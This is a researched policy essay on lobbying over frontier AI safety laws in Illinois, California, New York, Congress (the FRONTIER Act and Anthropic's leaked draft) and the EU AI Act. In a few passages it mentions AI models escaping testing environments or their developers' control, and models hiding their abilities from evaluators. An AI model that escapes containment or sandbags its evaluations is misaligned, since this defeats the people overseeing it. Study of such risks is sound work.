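State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the liability bill that OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed, on 4 February 2026. It would have protected developers only if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to PPC Land (2026), they also had to meet the bill's requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports. A developer could do so by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to BillTrack50.

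From the start, the Illinois bill included almost the same pair of alternatives that OpenAI had asked Newsom for six months earlier. OpenAI may therefore have helped shape the draft, but Cunningham could also have taken the idea from OpenAI's letter, which was already public.

Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called Illinois's SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Fortune (2026) reported. He exaggerated, since the bill would have removed liability for ordinary carelessness but kept it for reckless and intentional harm. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) is the bill's referral to the Senate's AI and Social Media Committee on 18 February, and it was still there in mid-April.

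The legislature passed SB 315 instead. Five senators voted against it, and the House passed it unanimously. Its main provisions take effect in January 2027. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told the same committee that the company preferred federal rules but was open to a coordinated approach by the states, according to Audacy.

The drafters of Illinois's SB 315 modelled it on the California and New York laws. The penalties are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026), the same as in New York's amendment. The main difference is the yearly audit, the first in any state according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Audits begin in 2028, two years before they would have begun under a provision that California abandoned. New York also initially passed a similar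 provision, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, but later abandoned it. Illinois enacted the audit requirement with the support of two labs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs push every state towards the weakest version.

Explaining why he signed the bill, Governor Pritzker said Congress and the president had failed to act "because many are captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

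### Twenty-six changes compared

The table covers the main changes to three bills: SB 1047 in August 2024, SB 53 between mid-July and September 2025, and the RAISE Act between its passage and the January 2026 amendment. It leaves out Illinois because the useful comparison there is with other states' laws. A dash means that no written request for that change from a lab or trade association is publicly known, though someone may still have asked for it.

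| Provision | Before | After | Who asked in writing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: civil penalties | with or without harm | only for harm or imminent risk | Anthropic | weakening |
| SB 1047: standard of safety | "reasonable assurance" | "reasonable care" | Anthropic | weakening |
| SB 1047: regulator | new Frontier Model Division | existing agency | Anthropic | weakening |
| SB 1047: false compliance statements | perjury | no new criminal liability | Anthropic | weakening |
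| SB 1047: details of tests | fixed before training | recorded before release | Anthropic | weakening |
| SB 1047: contractors' whistleblowing programmes | contractors run their own | contractors can use the developer's | Anthropic, which wanted contractors left out | weakening |
| SB 1047: uniform pricing | required | dropped | Anthropic | weakening |
| SB 1047: fine-tuned models | no permanent threshold | exempt below $10 million | Anthropic | narrowing |
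| SB 1047: safety protocols | filed with the state | published with redactions | Anthropic | strengthening |
| SB 1047: rules for auditors | optional guidance | binding | — | strengthening |
| SB 53: independent audits | yearly from 2030 | none | — | weakening |
| SB 53: maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | trade associations | weakening |
| SB 53: updating who is covered | attorney general, by regulation | legislature, after yearly advice | — | weakening |
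| SB 53: whistleblowing contractors | protected | not protected | Anthropic, in 2024 | weakening |
| SB 53: risk assessments of internal models | public | confidential summaries to the state | — | weakening |
| SB 53: revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million | — | narrowing |
| SB 53: stolen model weights | report any theft | report only after death or injury | — | narrowing |
| SB 53: lawful federal activity | no exemption | exempt | Anthropic, in 2024, for military and intelligence work | narrowing |
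| SB 53: catastrophic risk | more than 100 casualties | more than 50 | — | strengthening |
| RAISE Act: maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | — | weakening |
| RAISE Act: unsafe models | release banned | ban removed | — | weakening |
| RAISE Act: start date | March 2026 | January 2027 | — | weakening |
| RAISE Act: companies covered | by training cost | by revenue above $500 million | — | narrowing |
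| RAISE Act: reportable incidents | increased risk of harm | mostly actual harm | — | narrowing |
| RAISE Act: lawful federal activity | no exemption | exempt | — | narrowing |
| RAISE Act: oversight office | none | in the Department of Financial Services | — | strengthening |

Fifteen changes weakened a bill, seven narrowed one and four strengthened one, so the critics who expect bills to get weaker are right about the direction of the late edits. But this count gives every change equal weight, and losing an annual audit matters far more than losing a reference to perjury. Some of the weakening may also have reduced safety only slightly. For example, Anthropic made the practical point that nobody can specify every test before training begins.

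None of the changes can fairly be said to entrench incumbents. Most of the cuts helped every covered developer, and the revenue thresholds exempted smaller ones. Removing the uniform pricing rule came closest, because it might have let a large cloud company charge a rival lab more for computing power. But start-ups, the companies most likely to be harmed by the removal, had criticised the rule.

Anthropic's published requests match nine of the ten changes to SB 1047, two of the nine to SB 53 and none of the seven to the RAISE Act. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 was unusually detailed and became public, whereas the bargaining over the two later bills left few public documents, so the lower counts do not show that labs lost influence after 2024. The table probably exaggerates Anthropic's importance relative to other companies for the same reason. Google and Meta also wrote at length about SB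 1047, and some of their requests may have overlapped with Anthropic's.

Anthropic also asked for one of the changes that strengthened SB 1047. It proposed that developers publish their protocols instead of filing them with the state. The amended bill required developers to publish the protocols and also send them to the attorney general.

### Who else wanted the changes

Opposition from trade associations explains the cuts to SB 53 better than Anthropic's lobbying does. Five associations opposed the bill as it stood, while Anthropic endorsed it, and the committee said the changes were a response to the opposition. Other labs may have influenced the result through their trade associations.

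Another California bill suggests how much a company can influence legislation at this stage. In 2024, Assembly member Josh Lowenthal proposed fines of up to $1 million for social media companies that harmed children. By the time the bill left the Senate Appropriations Committee, the fines were lower and the legal test was harder to meet. Pluribus News reported that the changes "hewed closely to Meta's recommendations". Lowenthal shelved the bill. Meta had interests in that bill that it doesn't have in frontier safety, but SB 53's audit requirement was removed during the same end-of-session rush a year later.

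Start-ups and open-source developers had the most to gain from the fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047. Calvin explained it as a protection for open-source work and didn't mention Anthropic. The bill would therefore probably have included some kind of exemption even without Anthropic's letter, although the $10 million figure may have come from the letter.

Advice from the expert working group explains much of SB 53's overall shape and several of the July additions, including the audits. It can't explain the removal of the audits, because the group had recommended third-party assessment, or the higher revenue threshold, because the group had warned against relying on company size.

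The governors' preferences matter most in New York, where a sponsor has confirmed what Hochul's office demanded. In California, Newsom had already vetoed one bill, so Wiener had good reason to accept cuts that would secure a signature. A sponsor may therefore give up a clause to avoid a likely veto, regardless of what any lab has asked for. Companies may still have influenced the outcome, since they lobby governors too.

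### How far one change leads back to Anthropic

SB 1047 protected whistleblowers who worked for a developer's contractors and subcontractors as well as the developer's own employees. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove every whistleblower requirement that covered contractors. It argued that the wording would cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors, potentially hundreds of thousands of contractors and their staff, and that California's existing whistleblower law protected only employees. Wiener made the rules easier for contractors to follow but kept them in the bill. Anthropic complained again in August, telling Newsom that the bill's whistleblower protections were too expansive.

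The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had already excluded food vendors. The only contractors covered by its whistleblower protections were outside organisations whose work for a developer concerned catastrophic risk, along with their employees. This group is small but important for safety because it includes third-party evaluators. An evaluator who found that a lab was hiding a dangerous test result could have reported it to the attorney general, and the lab could not have used a contract to prevent this. The September text removed contractors from the protections entirely.

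Anthropic had asked for this result in writing, and it gave Wiener's office technical help while the text was changing. The Public Press found in state records that the company also spent $200,000 on lobbying related to SB 53. This makes Anthropic a plausible source of the change.

Several facts suggest that Anthropic may not have prompted the removal of contractors. Its known request concerned a much broader clause in a different bill, and its argument about food vendors no longer applied. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic objected to the narrower version in 2025. All the other large developers had the same interest in removing contractors, and Wiener was also negotiating with TechNet and the governor's office. A legislative lawyer might also have suggested the change to match existing employment law.

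The rest of the whistleblower section doesn't follow Anthropic's 2024 letter closely. The company had wanted to protect only reports about false statements or failures to follow a safety protocol. SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the developer hasn't broken any rules. If Anthropic had controlled the drafting, it would probably have removed that protection too, unless it had changed its mind since 2024.

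The evidence indicates that Anthropic wanted contractors out of California's law in 2024 and may have helped to remove them in 2025, but the change could easily have happened without the company. A marked-up draft from Anthropic that deleted the 2025 clause would make the case for its influence much stronger, especially if the draft predated any similar request from TechNet or the governor's office. The Public Press asked for Wiener's records of contact with the industry, but officials refused, citing the exemption for lawmakers' correspondence in the state's Legislative Open Records Act.

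## Federal bills, preemption and text drafted by companies

A single act of Congress could replace most of the AI safety rules that the states negotiated. Federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The main proposals for a federal AI safety law would all preempt state laws to some degree.

A preemption clause can set a ceiling, which stops states from going beyond the federal rule, or a floor, which states can build on. Congress can also block state laws without replacing them. OpenAI and Google supported such a proposal in 2025, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. The federal bills of 2026 offer safety duties in exchange for limits on the states, so their value depends on whether the public would gain more protection than it lost.

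### Why preemption matters to the labs

Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. In the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave the country behind China. In 2025, 38 states together enacted more than 100 AI laws on subjects from deepfakes to automated hiring, according to Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026).

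The argument is weaker for frontier safety because the California, New York and Illinois laws that the federal bills target are much alike. New York and Illinois borrowed from California's law. A lab that reported incidents within 72 hours, as New York requires, and paid for the yearly audit that Illinois requires would have little extra to do in California.

Preemption would do more to protect labs from future state laws than from existing ones. California dropped its audit requirement in 2025, and Illinois enacted one the next year. Under a federal ceiling without audits, Illinois could not have done so. Labs content with the federal rule would only have had to defend it, while anyone who wanted a stricter one would have had to get it through both houses of Congress, where most campaigns to change policy fail, as Baumgartner and his colleagues found.

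There are also good public-interest reasons for a federal law. A dangerous model can do harm in every state at once, and federal agencies, unlike states, have classified knowledge about weapons. But these are reasons for federal duties, which Congress could impose while still letting states add their own.

### The June draft and the trip to Austin

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which members publish for comment before they introduce a bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would also have required them to hire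 a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards.

In return, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model, according to text quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The ban would have lasted three years. The words "continue in effect" extend it to existing laws, though some accounts described it as a freeze on new ones. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed a California law on training data among those the draft would displace. It described the three states' frontier safety laws as "federalized", meaning that they would be replaced by a national version, which state attorneys general could help enforce.

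Safety groups objected to the breadth of the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard should protect people at least as well as the state laws it preempts. The draft would have weakened protection on watermarks for AI-generated images, audio and video by replacing part of a California requirement with voluntary standards.

Four days before the release, a dozen congressional aides had returned from three days of tours, dinners and briefings in Austin, Texas. The ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is a technology trade association, sponsored the trip. Shaw reports that the aides met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that were lobbying for industry-friendly rules. The aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, a member of the Republican whip's staff and the legislative directors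 of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force. The trade association's chief executive praised the draft soon after it came out and said he looked forward to working on "preemptive federal AI legislation".

The trip is unlikely to have changed much of Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which ran to 269 pages, had long been expected in Washington, and appeared four days after the trip ended. It could have had more influence on what happened to the bill afterward, which the aides' offices would help decide. It gave companies three days with people whom most advocacy groups struggle to meet for half an hour. But the next version moved away from the broad preemption that the trade association had welcomed.

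### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, after developing it as part of the larger draft. Its preemption clause covers what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they handle it, and incident reports. States would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. This resolved the main objection of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that now backs the bill, according to Trahan's office.

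Several people involved credited outside criticism for the change. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, had been worried by the June draft but called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Publishing a draft before introducing the bill gave groups with little money a chance to change it.

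However, the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit. Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the ban, so the labs would have had to persuade Congress again. Under the FRONTIER Act, the states' supporters would have to get Congress to repeal the clause. The July clause therefore restricts states more than the June one did on frontier safety, which both versions covered.

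Other protections also shrank between the June draft and the July bill. The duty to hire a licensed assessor now applies only to the very largest developers. The June draft banned retaliation against whistleblowers, but the July bill has no section on them. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft also authorised $100 million a year for the agency in charge, while the July bill names no sum. It relies on a new Commerce Department official, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of definitions. The public record doesn't show who asked for these changes.

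The bill would still improve on California's law in several ways. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights within 72 hours, not only thefts that lead to death or injury. Each day a violation continued could bring another penalty of up to $1 million. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue.

The state laws could lapse before the federal duties begin. The U.S. House text gives large developers a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but does not delay preemption. If the bill became law in March 2027, California might immediately lose the power to enforce its framework requirement, while the federal one would not apply until March 2028. A court could avoid this gap by relying on the wording of the preemption clause, which bars only "new substantive obligations", but Rep. Trahan's office names all three existing state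 laws as that clause's targets.

LegiScan lists no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to two committees on the same day. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). House plans from November 2026 would set a minimum federal standard and leave stronger state laws in force. Illinois could then keep requiring its audits whatever Congress decided about them, and labs would lose the protection from future state laws that makes preemption valuable to them.

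### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft never names the company, but Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reports that each page is labelled "Privileged & Confidential" and carries a note that the draft was last edited on 29 September. The findings section is empty, and some penalties are blank, so the draft's fines can't be fully compared with those in other bills.

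The draft is unusually good evidence of what a lab wants because the exact wording of the request is public, though there is no result yet. In California in 2025, the changes to the bill are public but most of the companies' requests aren't. The draft can't have shaped the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced two months before the draft was last edited, but the bill is a useful comparison because it shows what members of both parties were already willing to propose.

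| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | trained with more than 10^26 operations | trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Evaluators | licensed by the Commerce Department, which can revoke the licence | register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Evaluations | at least every six months, for very large developers | every 180 days |
| Power to block a model | Commerce Secretary | federal court, if Commerce asks |
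| Harm threshold | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Court's role | reviews the final order afterwards, with deference | decides before any block, without deference |
| First block lasts | up to 45 days | 45 days |
| State laws displaced | disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | much the same, plus state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
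| Later rules | Commerce must set minimum standards and review them yearly | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

### Evaluators

Both bills let the lab choose and pay its evaluator. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of winning the next contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

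The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem with a licence that evaluators can lose. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. Commerce must revoke the licence if the evaluator is found to have verified models that lack adequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. An evaluator whose whole business depends on the licence would have a strong reason not to be lenient with a client.

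An administration that disliked the FRONTIER Act could keep its strictest duty from ever taking effect by leaving evaluators' licence applications unanswered, because the largest developers don't need an evaluator until a year after Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client. The Act also shields licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main fear would be losing the licence. Anthropic's design avoids the problem of unanswered applications, but a register of evaluators who vouch for themselves is a weak safeguard. The bill could instead have given Commerce a deadline for issuing licences.

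### The power to block a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a new model immediately if, for example, the department learned that the model was about to help someone release a biological weapon. The Secretary could do so without warning if the danger left no time for it. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing within the department, which would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Courts could not intervene until the Secretary issued a final order, except on constitutional grounds. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. A judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful or unreasonable, not merely because the judge would have decided differently.

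Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal court in Washington before blocking a model. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge wouldn't have to defer to either. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a block would cause "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments for one of that bill's sponsors, objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

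An instruction to weigh only the downsides of blocking could change a judge's decision in a close case, though a judge who had just heard evidence of an imminent attack would be unlikely to ignore the victims. Commerce would also have to convince a judge who may know little about AI, using information that comes largely from an evaluator the lab has chosen.

Anthropic had reason to worry about giving the power to one official. The Trump administration had already informally restricted Anthropic's most powerful models in June. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary, a political appointee, overrule the department's own AI official. A Secretary who wanted to punish a lab could take its best product off the market for several weeks before a judge reviewed the reasons.

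Anthropic's draft makes a wrongful suspension less likely, while the FRONTIER Act makes it less likely that a dangerous model stays in use. A wrongful suspension costs a company money and interrupts its customers' service, but a wrongful release could kill many people, so it makes sense to let the government act first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, suggests giving the government formal power to take a model down immediately and letting the company quickly challenge the decision in court. This would address much of Anthropic's concern without delaying protection for the public, but neither bill provides for it.

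Calvin also thought the draft might make it harder to block a model than under existing law. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that it would bar other federal agencies and officials from suspending them too. The FRONTIER Act has a similar limit at the federal level, making the Secretary's order the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. But it pairs this limit with a power that is much easier to use.

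### Thresholds, later rules and the draft's stronger points

The harm thresholds attracted criticism, but they are nearly the same in both bills. Both use the figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, and both require the danger to be imminent before anyone can block a model. Anthropic's draft covers fewer ways of causing the harm. Bot Mutiny lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as thefts, assaults and other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

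A bigger problem is that Anthropic's draft would be hard to update. If researchers found a reliable way to detect when a model was hiding its abilities, the Commerce Department could make evaluators use it under the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could require this, because the draft gives the department no power to set such standards and bars states from doing so. Purser argued that anyone preempting state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". A law that is hard to update is an odd proposal from a company whose leaders expect AI to advance very fast. Hashim notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems might fully take over their own improvement in 2027.

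The draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in other ways. Its computing threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover models that the FRONTIER Act misses, and Commerce could raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold but not lower it. The draft also addresses the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control, which the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. Despite his criticism, Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security and on what happens when a model breaks out of containment. Houchin had pointed out in July that an advanced system had just escaped its developer's testing environment, so containment was a practical concern.

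These additions are valuable, but they don't make up for the weaker evaluators and the added difficulty of obtaining a block. A duty to contain a model is less useful if the evaluator checking it is lenient and the government can't act quickly when containment fails. Overall, the draft is weaker than the bill Obernolte and Trahan had already introduced.

### Anthropic's changing explanation

Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented the proposals in the company's June framework and said, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." The draft only partly matched the framework, which listed several options for giving the government the power to block models. The draft turned these options into one demanding procedure.

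After a weekend of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, published a longer reply. Congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, he wrote, and the company had shared the draft with a small number of them. It didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legislative language. He made these points about the main criticisms:

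- On preemption, he said the company would revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. The draft already left room for state laws on children and whistleblowers, and for lawsuits under state common law.
- On blocking, he compared the court's role to existing procedures for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He wanted protection against abuse but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".
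- On thresholds, he said Anthropic had taken the figures from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Mowshowitz thought the comparison with workplace safety missed the point, because a factory accident is limited in a way that losing control of an AI system might not be. He also objected to offering such a text at all as late as September. If members compromised between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the result would be weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Other labs could also point out that even the company best known for supporting regulation had asked for no more than that draft.

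Dario Amodei gave a different account on 7 December. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the text but that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document and had made the preemption language too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join the company's lobbying in the coming months.

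The accounts agree that congressional offices asked for help, which fits Hall and Deardorff's view of lobbying as free work for busy legislators. They are harder to reconcile on whether the draft represented the company. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may well not have read it. But the policy office had been advocating the framework for four months, gave the text to the offices most likely to use it and defended it when it leaked, so for a legislator who received it, the draft was Anthropic's position.

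The episode also weakens Anthropic's argument that being near the front of AI development lets it push for stronger rules. It had publicly called for a law stronger than any state's, but the text it offered privately was weaker than the leading federal bill. This doesn't prove that the company acted in bad faith, since a lawyer's first draft often protects the client more than the client intended. The revision Anthropic has promised will be better evidence of its intentions, especially if it adds licensing and a power to block models more quickly.

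### OpenAI's route through the states

OpenAI has pursued a national standard partly by supporting state laws. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). The company encourages states to adopt similar laws, which Congress can later make national, rather than waiting for Congress to act first. Stan adds that OpenAI has asked California to toughen a law the company once opposed, and has also asked for mandatory federal rules.

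This strategy gives a lab much of what it wants from preemption even if Congress never acts, because similar state laws are cheaper to follow. It can also strengthen rules, as when OpenAI supported the audits in Illinois. But a state that wants to go further has to explain why its law should differ from the others, as New York found when its governor insisted on California's approach. Stan argues that OpenAI's apparently conflicting positions make sense together because the company helps write the rules in each case. That is plausible, but a company that only wanted consistent rules would behave in much the same way.

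OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigned against New York's RAISE Act and wants a national framework to override state rules. His donations are personal, so they don't prove company policy, but legislators may not care about the difference when they decide how to vote.

### Super PACs on both sides

Leading the Future raised about $125 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman were among its largest backers. Meta planned to spend about $65 million through its own super PACs, mainly on state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and works with super PACs in both parties. Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a prominent critic of the June draft's preemption clause, helps lead that effort.

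Anthropic's donation was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, but it gave candidates who supported safety laws some protection. It also suggests that the labs were not fully united behind preemption, since the campaign it funded was led by an opponent of broad preemption. A few months later, however, Anthropic's own draft proposed a form of preemption that the company has since admitted was too broad.

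It is hard to show that this money changed a bill. When Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, Leading the Future made him its first target, and other legislators could easily see that as a warning. If a legislator dropped a bill for fear of such a campaign, no amendment would show it. But the July preemption clause was less sweeping than the June one, so the spending had at least not secured the broad version. The threat may work better on legislators who haven't yet taken a position than on sponsors whom advocacy groups are also pressing in public.

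### The chemical safety law of 2016

Congress had made a similar bargain over chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was so weak that in 1991 a court overturned most of the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos. States began to restrict chemicals themselves, and manufacturers came to prefer a stronger federal law that would limit what states could do. Their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, supported the reform that President Obama signed in June 2016.

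In March 2015, Hearst newspapers examined a Word file containing an early draft of the Senate bill and found the council's name in the file's properties. Senator Barbara Boxer, who opposed the draft, cited this as evidence that the industry had written it. The council denied that the properties showed where the text had come from. File properties can identify whose software created a file, but the council's name would also appear if one of its lobbyists had pasted a senator's text into a new document to mark it up. Anthropic's confirmation of its own draft is much stronger evidence of authorship.

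The chemical law limits states more gradually than the FRONTIER Act would. States lose the power to restrict a chemical once the federal agency has regulated it or found that it poses no unreasonable risk. They also generally can't adopt new restrictions while the agency evaluates a high-priority chemical. But they kept restrictions adopted before 22 April 2016, and they can still act on chemicals the agency hasn't taken up. An AI law that worked this way would leave California's reporting duties in force until Commerce had its own system running.

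The reform slowly led to stronger federal rules. It removed the legal test that had defeated the asbestos ban and set deadlines for evaluating chemicals. In March 2024, nearly eight years after the law passed, the agency banned the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. It could do so because Congress had given it the power to write new rules as evidence accumulated. Anthropic's draft offered the public less on that point than the chemical industry had accepted.

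## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Congress is still debating a law on frontier models, but the EU AI Act already covers them. Companies have had several chances to change its rules:

1. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act.
2. During 2022 and 2023 the Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament each wrote their own version.
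3. Negotiators from the three institutions agreed on a final text in December 2023, mostly behind closed doors.
4. From autumn 2024 to July 2025, independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models.
5. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, and a revised version of them became law in July 2026.

The Commission's proposal regulated AI by its use. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have had strict duties, because hiring counted as high-risk. Most of the rules would not have applied to a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, because it had no single intended use. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council's meetings, proposed articles to cover such models.

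### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper on the Act in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. *TIME* obtained the paper in 2023 through freedom of information requests, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* quotes OpenAI as saying that policymakers had asked for its views.

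OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. Three of its requests were:

- The French text exempted a developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the developer had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI wanted to drop that exception and instead make developers check for misuse periodically and take reasonable steps against it.
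- A draft report for Parliament's lead committees classed AI as high-risk if it generated text that could pass for a person's, or realistic fake audio or video. OpenAI wanted to rely on duties to disclose AI-generated content.
- A company that substantially modified a high-risk system would have to assess it again. OpenAI wanted to exempt safety improvements that the company didn't expect to cause harm.

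OpenAI had a good argument on the first point, because a company that could lose its exemption by discovering misuse would have a reason not to look for it. But under OpenAI's replacement, a developer could have known about widespread misuse and kept the exemption, as long as its countermeasures were reasonable.

OpenAI got what it asked for in the second request. The final Act relies on disclosure rather than classing a text or image generator as high-risk merely because its output looks real. Lawmakers dropped the exemption in the first request when they wrote separate duties for general-purpose models. The Act has no general exemption for safety updates, although a company can avoid a new assessment for changes it planned and described in the original assessment.

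Dropping the high-risk label for generators made the Act narrower than the committees' draft. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* treats this as a success for the company and says OpenAI had also encouraged lawmakers to create a separate category for powerful general models. But Microsoft and Google had already argued that strict duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses. The Commission's 2021 proposal had also dealt with deepfakes through disclosure, so OpenAI was asking lawmakers to keep an approach they might have kept anyway.

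### The campaign by European developers

Parliament's version, approved in June 2023, would have required every developer of a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many uses) to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. Some of the most effective opposition came from Europe. That summer the French developer Mistral AI opened a lobbying office in Brussels under Cédric O, a former French digital minister known to have influence with President Macron, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). The Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in the EU.

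In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, could tell these governments that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American models, an argument Google and OpenAI could hardly make.

American companies wanted lighter obligations too, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes the large member states as supporting Big Tech's campaign. Mistral also partners with American technology firms. This makes it hard to tell how much of the pressure on these governments was European, but they had industrial reasons of their own to resist Parliament's text.

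*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) used responses to public consultations to compare different groups' preferences. All types of group were concerned about AI and supported regulation in some form. Businesses were less concerned than the others and more in favour of lax rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. This fits the split over foundation models, in which governments with AI companies to protect led the resistance. But the study measured preferences, so it can't show that any government adopted its companies' view.

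After 36 hours of talks in December 2023, negotiators agreed on binding duties, so the three governments did not get their main demand. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the articles quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). That threshold is a tenth of California's. Developers of open models without systemic risk are exempt from most of the documentation duties, which suited Mistral.

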